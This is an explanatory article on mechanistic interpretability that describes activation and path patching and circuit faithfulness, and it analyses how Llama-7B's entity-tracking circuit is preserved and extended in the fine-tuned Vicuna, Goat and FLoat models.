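# Pretrained circuits preserved and reused after task fine-tuning of language models

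## Circuits, fine-tuning and what it means to preserve a mechanism

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been pretrained. A language model is pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, then fine-tuned on a smaller and narrower dataset, such as conversations, computer code or arithmetic problems. The model usually gets better at whatever the new data contains. This improvement could come from a mechanism that formed during fine-tuning, or from one that formed during pretraining and became more reliable with fine-tuning. Test scores do not distinguish between the two, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour, compare the insides of a *base model* (the model before the fine-tuning under study) with those of its fine-tuned version.

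The question arose because fine-tuning kept improving tasks that it did not train. Kim and Schuster reported in 2023 that models trained on code were better at entity tracking, which means answering correctly about things that a text described earlier. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found that two versions of the language model Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic problems correctly answered 82% of questions about which object was in which box, against 66% for the base model. In the paper's conference slides, Bau, Rott Shaham and colleagues also cite a model that came to follow instructions in French after training on human feedback in English. It is hard to see how arithmetic problems could have taught a new procedure for tracking objects in boxes, so the most obvious explanation is that fine-tuning improved a mechanism the base model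 already had. But arithmetic could also have trained some general component, such as one that copies a value from far back in the text, which then contributes to the box task for the first time.

### Inside a transformer

The prompt "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q. Box F contains the" is a shortened version of those in the Llama-7B study, and the correct next word is "apple". A transformer, the kind of network behind all the models discussed here, first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the initial value of the *residual stream* at the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the original vector plus everything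 the layers up to that point have added.

Each layer adds two kinds of output. *Attention heads* move information from earlier positions to the current one. A head computes a query from the current position i and a key from each position j ≤ i, and the match between query and key sets a weight Aᵢⱼ. The head also computes a value W_V xⱼ from the residual stream xⱼ at each position j. It then adds W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ at position i, which is the weighted sum of the values passed through an output matrix W_O. Fine-tuning could therefore change where a head gets its information, which depends on Aᵢⱼ, without changing what it copies from there, which depends on W_V and W_O, or the reverse. The *MLP*, a small feed-forward network that comes after the heads, works on each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into *logits*,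 one score for each token in the vocabulary; a higher logit means a more probable token. In the example, the logit for "apple" minus the logit for "computer" measures how clearly the model favours the right box.

Circuit research depends on being able to replace one attention head's contribution without changing the other heads in its layer, which is possible because the heads run in parallel and their outputs are added together. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A *circuit* is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The paper's example is a circuit of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. It supplies the missing name in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to ...", where the answer is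 "Mary".

### Why head 3 of layer 21 is still head 3 of layer 21

Comparing a head before and after fine-tuning requires knowing which head in one model corresponds to which head in the other. A label such as L21H3 (layer 21, head 3) only identifies a slot in the weight matrices. The order of the slots carries no meaning, because shuffling a layer's heads together with their weights does not change the sum they add to the residual stream. There is therefore no reason to expect the same function in the same slot of two models that started from different random weights. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), training runs that differed only in their random seed produced an induction head (a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what followed it) at head 0 of layer 1 in one model and head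 6 of layer 1 in another. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, had to compute which head of one BERT model best matched which head of another before they could sensibly average the two models.

Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it starts from the base model's weights. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, from Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ in the notation of *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021). That paper introduced the LoRA method, which freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains a small addition BA, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. B and A are thin matrices whose product has a low rank; for GPT-3, with matrices 12,288 numbers wide, a rank of one or two could be enough. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the base model when training begins. After training, BA can be added into W₀, which gives a matrix of the same shape in the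 same place. With either method, L21H3 in the fine-tuned model is a modified version of L21H3 in the base model.

A head keeps its label through fine-tuning, but whether it still does anything similar has to be tested. Some of the evidence that it usually does comes from model merging, which combines the weights of several models into one. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, attribute the success of merging models with a common base to the fact that fine-tuning tends to keep each hidden unit in the role that pretraining gave it. According to *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024), models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay within a single connected region of low error, while models fine-tuned from different ones do not. Verma and Elbayad caution that a shared starting point does not guarantee this. Long or aggressive training could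 in principle move a function to a different position in the network, and a position-by-position comparison would then wrongly show the mechanism as lost.

### Patching and ablation on one sentence

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation (its output on a given input) in one run with its activation from another run. On the box sentence, following the recipe that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out, it goes like this:

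1. Run the model on a source prompt that ends "Box Q contains the" and save the output of L21H3 at the last token. The right answer here is "computer".
2. Run the model on the original prompt, which ends "Box F contains the", but overwrite the output of L21H3 at the last token with the saved one. Later layers compute as usual.
3. Compare the logits for "apple" and "computer" with those of an unpatched run.

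If "computer" becomes more likely relative to "apple", the output of L21H3 depends on which box the question names. The two prompts are otherwise identical, so a head that only signals "an object comes next" shows no effect, even if the model relies on it heavily. Swapping a letter also keeps the source prompt an ordinary sentence, which is why *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends such token swaps.

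The direction of the patch also matters. Putting an activation from a wrong-answer run into a right-answer run (noising) tests whether the component is necessary. The reverse (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If either of two heads can produce the right answer alone, noising one of them changes nothing because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the answer.

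An ordinary patch affects everything downstream. Suppose an earlier head (the sender) brings the position of the right box to the last token, and L21H3 uses this to attend to "apple". Patching the sender would lower the logit for "apple", but so would patching a sender that worked through a different head. *Path patching* changes the sender's output only as L21H3 receives it, for instance only in the input to its query, and leaves the sender's routes through other heads unchanged. A drop is then evidence for the edge between the sender and L21H3. Prakash and colleagues score each path as (p_patch − p_org)/p_org, where p_org and p_patch are the probabilities of the correct token without and with the patch. For example, a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 gives −0.25. They add the paths with the most negative scores to the circuit.

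Sometimes the aim is to remove a component. A crude way is to set its output to zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results from this, perhaps because later components rely on the average value. *Mean ablation* replaces the output with its average over many inputs. Averaged over hundreds of box prompts with different objects and letters, the output of L21H3 no longer holds "apple", though it may still hold the information that an object's name belongs here. The information that remains depends on which prompts are averaged. One name always occurs twice in the Mary-and-John sentences, and an average over them would have kept the information that a name is repeated, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

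### Faithfulness and completeness

Mean ablation also provides a test for a proposed circuit: ablate every head outside it and see how well the model still does. Write F(model) for the full model's performance on the task, such as its accuracy, and F(circuit) for its performance with everything outside the circuit ablated. *Faithfulness* is F(circuit)/F(model). If the full model answers 80 of 100 box questions and the circuit alone answers 60, faithfulness is 0.75. (Wang and colleagues used the difference rather than the ratio; their circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.)

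Faithfulness, the ratio of the circuit's performance to the full model's, can exceed 1 because some heads make the right answer less likely and ablation removes them. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 189 heads did better alone than the intact model. The ratio also varies with the method of ablation, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues. Comparing faithfulness before and after fine-tuning can mislead because the full model's performance also changes. For example, if the base model and its circuit both answer 60 questions correctly, and after fine-tuning the model answers 80 and the same circuit 66, faithfulness drops from 1.0 to about 0.83 even though the circuit has improved.

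A circuit can be faithful and still omit components that the model can use. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough. One circuit alone would get a perfect faithfulness score. They therefore also test *completeness*, which requires |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|, the performance gap after removing K from both, to be small for every set K of the circuit's components. If K is the whole first circuit, the circuit's performance falls to nothing while the full model still works using the second. GPT-2 small behaves similarly. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because *backup heads* took over. Testing every K is infeasible, so studies test a sample. The GPT-2 circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole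 group of heads, but badly when K was found by searching for the worst case, with gaps of up to 87% of the original logit difference.

Backup heads are a particular problem for research on fine-tuning, because one that becomes active in the fine-tuned model looks like a new part of the circuit unless researchers have checked the circuit's completeness in the base model. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracks the indirect object identification circuit through fine-tuning and reports completeness scores alongside the circuits it recovers.

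### Four things that "preserved" can mean

The claim that a circuit survives fine-tuning can mean at least four things:

1. The same heads matter for the task.
2. Those heads do the same job.
3. They feed one another along the same edges.
4. Their activations are interchangeable: an activation from one model works inside the other.

These can come apart, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

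The claim that the same heads matter in both models is the weakest and the easiest to test. Researchers can search for the circuit separately in each model and compare the heads they find, or they can take the base model's circuit and measure its faithfulness inside the fine-tuned model. The claim would be undermined if the overlap were no larger than chance, or if the base circuit, alone in the fine-tuned model, did no better than a random set of heads of the same size. High faithfulness does not rule out a second, new circuit running in parallel.

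A head can stay in the circuit after fine-tuning but change its function, and a list of shared heads would not reveal the change. In the base model, the head might carry the position of the correct box ("the first one mentioned"), and in the fine-tuned model, the box's letter. Both would produce large patching effects on ordinary prompts, so telling them apart requires prompts in which position and letter point to different answers. If the answer after patching follows position in one model and letter in the other, the head's function has changed.

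Fine-tuning could also rewire a circuit while its heads keep their roles. For example, the sender might still find the right position and L21H3 might still fetch "apple", but the information might now travel between them through an extra head, while the direct edge carries almost nothing. Detecting this requires path patching or another method that scores edges, run on both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model.

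Interchangeability means that the two models encode information in the same format. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating every matrix that interacts with the residual stream would leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Two models could therefore have the same heads, with the same functions and connections, and still encode "first box" in different directions. Prakash and colleagues test for this with *cross-model activation patching* (CMAP), which gives both models the same input and patches activations from one into the other. If activations from the better, fine-tuned model did not improve the base model's answers, that would count against interchangeability. A success is harder to interpret, because an activation late in the network already contains the results of earlier computation, so a transplanted answer can work even if the two models reached it by different routes.

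### Strengthened heads, recruited heads and chance overlap

When fine-tuning preserves a circuit, the model's higher task score still needs an explanation. A *strengthened head* was already in the base model's circuit and does the same job with a larger effect after fine-tuning, which is consistent with the old mechanism working better. A *recruited head* joins the circuit during fine-tuning, which partly changes the mechanism even if the head only duplicates what other heads already did.

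In practice, it can be hard to tell a recruited head from a strengthened one. Path patching ranks heads but sets no cut-off, as Prakash and colleagues acknowledge, so the researcher has to choose one. A head that scores just below the cut-off in the base model and just above it after fine-tuning counts as recruited, although "strengthened" would describe it better. Researchers can check for this by looking up the recruited heads' scores in the base model.

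Counts of shared heads also need a baseline. If two circuits of n₁ and n₂ heads were random draws from a model with N heads, each head in the first would have a probability of n₂/N of being in the second. The expected number in common, the *chance overlap*, is therefore

n₁ × n₂ / N

If a base circuit of 24 heads and a fine-tuned circuit of 30 were drawn at random from the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they would share 24 × 30 / 144 = 5 heads on average, so an overlap of five is not evidence of preservation. An overlap of ten would be unusual for random draws (the standard deviation is a little under two), and an overlap of twenty would be almost impossible. This calculation assumes that every head is equally eligible. If both circuits can only come from the 72 heads in the upper half of the model, the expected overlap doubles to ten. The expected overlap also grows with circuit size. A fine-tuned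 circuit of 120 heads, drawn from all 144, would include 20 of the base circuit's 24 heads on average.

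## The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions

The Llama-7B study uses a deliberately simple box task. Each prompt describes seven objects in seven boxes labeled with random letters, and the model must name the object in one of the boxes. The objects never move, and each object's name is a single token, so checking the next token is enough to score the answer. Naming one of the seven objects at random would give an accuracy of 0.14.

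Prakash and colleagues took the task from Kim and Schuster's dataset but changed the wording. In the original, the description "Box F contains the apple" starts with the same words as the question, "Box F contains the". A model can answer by finding the earlier text that matches the question and copying the next word, as an induction head does, without relating objects to boxes. In the new wording, "The apple is in Box F", the object comes before the label, so this copying fails. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the object first for the same reason.

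### Four models from one set of weights

Llama-7B is the base model. Vicuna-7B is Llama-7B fine-tuned on conversations that users shared on the site ShareGPT. Liu and Low (2023), in *Goat*, made Goat-7B by training Llama-7B for one pass over about a million computer-generated arithmetic questions. They applied LoRA, with a rank of 64, only to the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention heads, so Goat-7B's MLPs have the same weights as Llama-7B's. Prakash and colleagues trained FLoat-7B on the same data as Goat-7B but without LoRA, so every weight could change.

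On 500 box prompts, Llama scored 0.66, Vicuna 0.67, and Goat and FLoat 0.82 each. Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the 0.16 gain from arithmetic fine-tuning is real, but Vicuna's 0.01 gain is only five prompts and could easily be noise.

Arithmetic training might help because it gives a model a lot of practice at fetching tokens from earlier in the text, which is also the last step of the box task. In the data Liu and Low used to train Goat, the target answers start by repeating the sum in the question, and the worked solutions to long multiplications and divisions copy numbers from one step to the next. Prakash and colleagues do not test this explanation, and the gain may not be general. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) compared base models from several families with versions that had received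 additional training. Additional training on code clearly helped, but additional training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit, and neither did alignment tuning, which makes a model more usable as an assistant. Their study is about tracking changes of state, which the static box task leaves out, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Tracing the circuit backwards from the answer

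A node in this circuit is an attention head at one token position, so the same head can appear more than once. For each of 300 prompts, Prakash and colleagues wrote a noise prompt with different objects, labels and question. They then patched one path at a time with activations from the noise run and kept the paths that lowered the right answer's probability most when patched.

The search works backward from the output. In the first round, the paths run from each head directly to the logits, and the heads with the largest effects form group A. The second round finds group B through paths into group A's queries, which determine where its heads attend. The third round finds group C through paths into the values that group B copies, and the fourth finds group D through paths into the values that group C copies.

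| Group | Token position | Attends mainly to | Feeds into | Heads before pruning | Heads after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | last token | the right object | the logits | 50 | 40 |
| B | last token | the label in the question | queries of group A | 10 | 7 |
| C | the label in the question | the label's earlier mention | values of group B | 25 | 20 |
| D | the label's earlier mention | its own clause | values of group C | 5 | 5 |

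In the running example, information starts at the "F" of "The apple is in Box F", where group D attends to the tokens around it. Group C, at the "F" of the question, attends back to that earlier "F". Group B brings the result to the last token, and group A uses it to attend to "apple". The word "apple" never passes through the label in the question, because group A copies it directly from the object's own position. The noise prompts change objects, labels and question all at once, so a strongly negative score shows that a path carries something specific to the prompt, but not what. (Later tests indicated that groups B and C carry the object's position and group A the object itself.)

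Prakash and colleagues checked this route in Llama with a second method, attention knockout. They stopped one token position from attending to another in every layer, then lifted the block one layer at a time. The last token depended on the question's label in the early layers and on the correct object in the later ones. The label in the question depended on its earlier mention. Blocking a randomly chosen position did not reduce accuracy.

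These results concern only attention heads. Prakash and colleagues wanted to know how information moves between tokens, which attention heads do, so they assumed that every MLP takes part and kept them all. A circuit's accuracy is the accuracy of the chosen heads together with all the MLPs. If a circuit does better in FLoat than in Llama, retrained MLPs may be part of the reason. They cannot explain an improvement in Goat, because LoRA did not change the MLP weights.

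Tang and colleagues followed the same procedure in CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-2B and found groups A to D in both. Gemma does not descend from Llama, so it must have developed these groups during its own pretraining. Finding four groups at the same token positions in Goat therefore doesn't show that Goat inherited them from Llama, and the evidence for inheritance has to come from the individual heads. Tang and colleagues also found that the heads CodeLlama uses depend on the wording. When an instruction such as "Put the watch into Box 1" supplies the object, CodeLlama relies on many of the same heads in groups A and B but on mostly different ones in groups C and D. The Llama-7B results therefore apply to one sentence pattern, and a different pattern might give a different overlap.

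### Pruning from 90 heads to 72

Prakash and colleagues chose how far down each ranking to go and ended up with 90 heads. They then tried to remove the ones that contribute nothing. Similar heads can cover for one another, so for each head v they first knocked out a set K, made up of as many as 30% of the other heads in its group, choosing those whose absence made v matter most. Then they measured what v still added:

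(F(circuit without K) − F(circuit without K and v)) / F(circuit without K and v)

F is the accuracy over 500 prompts. Heads that added less than 1% were out, and 72 remained.

A threshold of 1% is very small for 500 prompts. Suppose the circuit without K answers 250 of them correctly. A head then passes the test only if removing it loses at least three more correct answers, since two is 0.8% (2/248) and three is 1.2% (3/247). Another sample of prompts could reverse many of these decisions, so the weaker heads would probably differ somewhat between two searches of the same model, let alone between two models.

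The published list has 72 entries but only 67 different heads, because several heads appear in more than one group. L11H23, for example, is in groups B, C and D. Llama-7B has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), so the circuit uses about 6.5% of them. The conference slides of Prakash and colleagues give a much smaller share because they count each head separately at every token position, for a total of 55,296 candidates. When every other head is mean-ablated, the circuit does as well as the full model, with an accuracy of 0.66.

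### The base circuit inside the fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues kept the same 72 entries in each fine-tuned model, mean-ablated all the other heads and measured accuracy again. They also searched for circuits from scratch in Goat and FLoat and tested those circuits in all four models.

| Model | Full model | Llama's circuit (72) | Goat's circuit (175) | FLoat's circuit (175) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
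| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Llama's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.97 in Vicuna, 0.89 in Goat and 0.88 in FLoat. Random circuits with the same number of heads at each position averaged between 0.00 and 0.01. These scores are below the 0.14 expected from guessing randomly among the seven objects, presumably because a model with nearly all its working heads averaged out no longer outputs any of the objects. The comparison shows that not just any 72 heads would work, but the random baseline is easy to beat.

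The scores of 0.89 and 0.88 also look better than they are. If the 72 heads had not improved at all, they would still have scored 0.66 in Goat, which gives a faithfulness of 0.80 (0.66/0.82). Fine-tuning improved the heads only enough to raise faithfulness from 0.80 to 0.89.

Goat's accuracy is 0.16 higher than Llama's. The accuracy of the original heads alone rises by 0.07 in Goat, from 0.66 to 0.73, and by 0.06 in FLoat. By this measure, the heads that did the task before fine-tuning account for a little under half of the improvement, and the rest requires heads outside the base circuit.

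That split is rough because ablation effects don't simply add up. The original heads might work better in Goat when the heads around them are intact, in which case some of the missing 0.09 would belong to them. The 0.07 is also subject to sampling error. If the two sets of 500 prompts were independent, its standard error would be about 0.03, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.13. The data support an improvement in the original heads but not a precise estimate of their share.

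Vicuna is barely better than Llama-7B at entity tracking, so its result cannot help explain how fine-tuning improves a model. The result is still evidence that the circuit survived a round of fine-tuning, since the same heads recover nearly all of Vicuna's performance.

In the abstract on the conference website, Prakash and colleagues write that both models track entities "with the same circuit", but in the paper they write "primarily the same circuit". The weaker wording fits the results better, at least for Goat and FLoat, where the original heads don't account for 0.09 and 0.10 of the accuracy.

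### Searching again in Goat and FLoat

Prakash and colleagues ran a fresh search in Goat and found a much larger circuit than the original. It has the same four groups at the same token positions, but 175 entries instead of 72, and its faithfulness in Goat is 0.99. The FLoat circuit also has 175 entries, and its faithfulness is 1.00. If fine-tuning had only strengthened the original heads, the search in Goat should have found roughly the same circuit. Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit.

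The sizes are weak evidence for this, because the searches started from different numbers of heads. Prakash and colleagues took the top 90 heads in Llama but the top 200 in Goat and in FLoat. In group D they took 5 heads in Llama and 40 in each of the other two, and pruning left 5 in Llama, 39 in Goat and 38 in FLoat. Llama's circuit could not have had more than 5 heads in group D, even if more heads contributed to the task. A search of Llama that also started from 200 heads would be a much better comparison.

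A rule for setting the cut-off would only partly help. Tang and colleagues cut each list of heads where the curve of sorted scores bends, which gave 106 heads for the object descriptions in CodeLlama-13B. In Gemma-2-2B, the same rule produced a circuit for the "Put" instruction that was not faithful enough, so they added heads one at a time until the circuit recovered 90% of the model's performance.

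The reverse test, which runs Goat's circuit inside Llama, is more informative about the added heads than their number is. In Llama, Llama's own circuit scores 0.66 and Goat's scores 0.77, so some of the heads found only in Goat must already have been useful for the task. Random circuits of the same size score about zero, but a stricter control would add a hundred random heads to Llama's circuit, and Prakash and colleagues don't report one. At least some of the added heads were doing the job before fine-tuning but fell below the search's cut-off, so "recruited" is probably the wrong word for them.

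Goat's circuit outperforms both Llama's circuit and the full Llama model, the latter by 0.11, and Vicuna improves by 0.09 in the same way. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the ablation removes heads that work against the right answer. They did not identify the heads, so this is speculation, but Wang and colleagues found heads of this kind in GPT-2 small. In Gemma-2-2B, Tang and colleagues found a circuit for the object descriptions that also outperformed the full model, and they explained it the same way.

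If the suggestion is right, fine-tuning may have improved Goat partly by suppressing heads that interfered, which would neither strengthen the circuit nor create a new one. With only Goat's 175 entries active, Llama scores 0.77 and Goat 0.81, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 0.16 to 0.04 when the other heads are inactive. The FLoat circuit doesn't show the same pattern. It scores 0.69 in Llama and 0.82 in FLoat, so most of the gap remains.

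### Is Goat's circuit a superset of Llama's?

Prakash and colleagues describe Goat's circuit as "approximately a superset" of Llama's. The table gives the overlap by group, with two estimates of chance overlap. The first draws heads at random from all 1,024, which understates chance overlap because group A heads tend to sit in later layers and group D heads in earlier ones. The second keeps the number of heads each circuit has in each layer, as counted in the published lists, and randomises only which heads are chosen.

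| Group | Llama | Goat | Shared | Chance, all 1,024 heads | Chance, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 68 | 27 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| B | 7 | 28 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 16 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| D | 5 | 39 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 | 3.8 | 11.1 |

An overlap of 54 heads is far more than expected by chance under either estimate. Matching the layers nearly triples the expected number, but 54 is still about five times that. Goat therefore uses many of the same individual heads as Llama, which is evidence for inheritance that the presence of the four groups alone could not provide.

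"Superset" is still too strong, even when qualified by "approximately". Goat's circuit lacks 18 of the 72 entries, although it has more than twice as many entries in total. Of the 18 missing entries, 13 are in group A.

Some of these losses are only changes of label, since five of the 13 group A heads (L14H13, L15H13, L15H18, L18H3 and L18H28) reappear in Goat's group B. Both groups act at the last token, so these heads are still in the circuit at the same position, but the search now selects them for their effect on other heads' queries instead of their direct effect on the logits. Treating A and B as one group raises the overlap to 59 of 72. Determining whether the five heads changed their connections or have both kinds of effect would require their scores on both paths in both models.

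The remaining 13 entries are missing altogether. The 1% pruning rule could account for some of them, and Prakash and colleagues point out that most of the heads with large effects in Llama still have large effects in Goat, so losing these entries matters less for the task than it may seem. For the same reason, a simple count of shared heads is a poor summary of what fine-tuning preserved, because it gives a head with a tiny effect the same weight as one the model depends on.

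### LoRA against full fine-tuning

FLoat, which was fine-tuned without LoRA, kept about as much of Llama's circuit as Goat did on most measures. Goat's preservation of the circuit is therefore probably not explained by LoRA's restriction to low-rank changes to the original weights. Both models reach 0.82, and Llama's circuit scores 0.73 in Goat and 0.72 in FLoat. FLoat's circuit, like Goat's, shares 54 of Llama's 72 entries. These are distributed over the groups in almost the same way as Goat's, with 27 in group A, 7 in B, 15 in C and 5 in D.

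Prakash and colleagues write that the Goat and FLoat circuits closely resemble each other. The two head lists share 113 entries out of 175, with 40 in group A, 18 in B, 28 in C and 27 in D. The additions relative to Llama are more informative. Goat's circuit has 121 entries that Llama's lacks, and 69 of these also appear in FLoat's, even though the two models were trained by different methods. The arithmetic data may strengthen these heads in particular, whichever weights are free to change. Or the heads may already have ranked just below the cut-off in Llama, in which case any search that started from 200 heads would have found them. Goat's circuit scores 0.77 in Llama, which favours the second explanation for at least some of the heads.

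The circuits are not interchangeable, though. Goat's circuit scores 0.79 in FLoat, 0.03 below the full model, and FLoat's circuit scores 0.76 in Goat, 0.06 below the full model. L21H3, a prominent head that Prakash and colleagues use to illustrate group A, is in Llama's and Goat's circuits but not in FLoat's. It may have ranked below the top 80 for group A in FLoat or failed the 1% test.

The comparison also uses only one model of each kind. On the model card, Prakash describes FLoat as very similar to Goat except that it was trained without LoRA, but lists no learning rate or length of training. Two full fine-tuning runs with different settings might differ from each other as much as FLoat differs from Goat. The pair does show that the gain on the box task didn't require retraining the MLPs, since Goat got the full 0.16 from changes to its attention weights.

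### Removing a whole group

The circuits found in Llama, Goat and FLoat recover almost all of their models' accuracy when all other heads are ablated, but that does not make them complete. To test completeness, Prakash and colleagues removed each group of heads in a model's circuit in turn, once from the full model and once from the circuit alone. The two accuracies would be equal if the circuit were complete.

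| Group removed | Llama: full / circuit | Goat: full / circuit | FLoat: full / circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.82 |
| A | 0.19 / 0.00 | 0.41 / 0.21 | 0.51 / 0.08 |
| B | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.15 / 0.11 |
| C | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.07 |
| D | 0.58 / 0.46 | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.57 |

Llama's circuit has gaps of about 0.2 for groups A and B and 0.12 for group D. The full model can partly compensate for losing these groups by using heads outside the circuit. Removing random subsets of the circuit gave a gap of about 0.1. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit is "not perfectly complete" and suggest that either the search missed some heads or backup heads took over. Counting any missed heads would make Llama's circuit larger and Goat's additions fewer, because those heads were already contributing in Llama. A backup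 head contributes only when something else fails, so leaving it out of the normal circuit is not a mistake.

The models differ most in how accurate they remain without Group A, the heads that the search identified as fetching the answer. Removing all 40 of these heads from Llama leaves an accuracy of 0.19, close to a random guess among the seven objects. Removing all 68 from FLoat leaves 0.51, and Goat falls between the two at 0.41. The arithmetic-trained models evidently have more ways of getting the object to the output than Llama, and some of these are outside even the 175-entry circuits. Fine-tuning may have improved backup heads along with the normal ones, or spread the last step over more heads than path patching found.

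Groups B and C leave much less room for alternatives. Without group C, Llama falls to 0.04, Goat to 0.06 and FLoat to 0.19. All three models depend on heads at the question's label, and 16 of Llama's 20 heads there are also in Goat's group C. This is probably the study's best evidence that the fine-tuned models still use the old mechanism, but it is indirect because the group that Prakash and colleagues removed from Goat had 40 heads, including 24 that are not in Llama's group C. Testing whether Goat still needs the original heads would require removing only Llama's 72 entries from Goat and leaving the additions in place. If Goat then kept most of its accuracy, the old circuit would still be present and working, since those entries score 0.73 on their own, but Goat would no longer need it.

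## What the entity-tracking heads do before and after fine-tuning

Goat and FLoat still depend on heads at the question's label, and many of these are the same heads that Llama uses. Fine-tuning could have changed what these heads do, because it altered the matrices that determine where each head reads and what it copies. The circuit search would not have detected such a change, because a head that carried "third clause" in Llama and "Box F" in Goat would have scored well in both.

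### Learning a mask over the heads

Prakash and colleagues used Desiderata-based Component Masking (DCM) to find out what information the heads carry. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method to locate the components that do a particular part of a task. A desideratum is a requirement for those components, defined by many triples of an original input, an alternate input and a target output. If the components carry the relevant information, replacing their activations on the original input with those from the alternate input should make the model output the target.

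Patching one head at a time can miss heads that work together, because the unpatched ones still supply the original information. DCM therefore searches for a whole set at once. It gives each component i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and replaces the component's activation v with

wᵢ v + (1 − wᵢ) vₐ

where vₐ is its activation on the alternate input. A weight of 1 leaves the component alone and a weight of 0 patches it completely. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the target more likely, while a penalty on the amount of patching keeps the set small. After training, each weight is rounded to 0 or 1, which gives a sparse binary mask. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

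The choice of triples strongly affects which components are found. Davies and colleagues looked for the components of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of a variable x before the model adds it to or subtracts it from another number. They first required only that patching from a prompt with a different x produce that prompt's answer. The resulting mask met this requirement 93% of the time, but it consisted of ten MLPs, nearly all in late layers, which probably hold the finished answer. Patching from a prompt with the same numbers but a different operation should have had no effect, because x was unchanged, but the model kept its original answer only 11% of the time. Training on both requirements selected nine attention heads and one MLP out of 1,640 components. This mask met the two requirements 84% and 82% of the time, and it also worked for multiplication, which was not in the training data.

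For the box task, Prakash and colleagues trained a separate mask for each kind of information within each group of Llama's circuit. They used 1,000 training examples and minimised

−logit(target) + 0.01 × Σ(1 − wᵢ)

Each fully patched head adds 0.01 to this loss, so including a head lowers the loss if it raises the target's logit by more than 0.01. Because this threshold is very low, the number of heads in a mask is better evidence of what information a group carries than of how much each head contributes.

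### "Cup", "pot" or "cross"

The published example has three boxes instead of seven. In the original input, Box X contains a document, Box Y a pot and Box Z a cross. The question is what Box X contains, so the right answer is "document". In the alternate input, Box A contains a book, Box B a cup and Box C a computer, and the final question depends on the test.

| Test | Box named in the alternate's question | Output if the patched heads carry this information |
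|---|---|---|
| Object | Box B | cup |
| Label | Box Y | pot |
| Position | Box C | cross |

In the object test, the alternate's answer is "cup". If the patched heads carry the object itself, the model outputs "cup", even though that word isn't in the original. If they carry the object's position, the model outputs "pot", which is second in the original's list, as "cup" is in the alternate's.

In the label test, the question in the alternate prompt is about Box Y. Heads that carry the label make the model output the contents of Box Y in the original prompt, the pot. In the position test, the answer to the alternate prompt is "computer", its third object. Heads that carry the position "third" make the model output the third object in the original prompt, "cross". Success in the position test is quite convincing because "cross" is not the right answer to either prompt, so the heads cannot simply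 have copied an answer from one run to the other.

The label test is weaker than the others because the alternate in the example has no Box Y, so its question has no answer. A head that only copies the label from the question would still pass the test, but a head that sends the label on only after finding the matching clause might fail.

### Roles of the four groups in Llama

All 40 heads in group A, which Prakash and colleagues call Value Fetchers, carry information about the object. This is the least surprising result, because these heads were found by searching for a direct effect on the logits, and they attend mainly to the correct object.

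Groups B and C mostly carry position. The position mask selected 5 of the 7 heads in group B (Position Transmitters) and 14 of the 20 in group C (Position Detectors). Along this part of the route, Llama therefore moves the object's position rather than the word "apple" or the letter "F". Group C detects the correct object's position, group B passes that position to the last token, and group A uses it to fetch the object.

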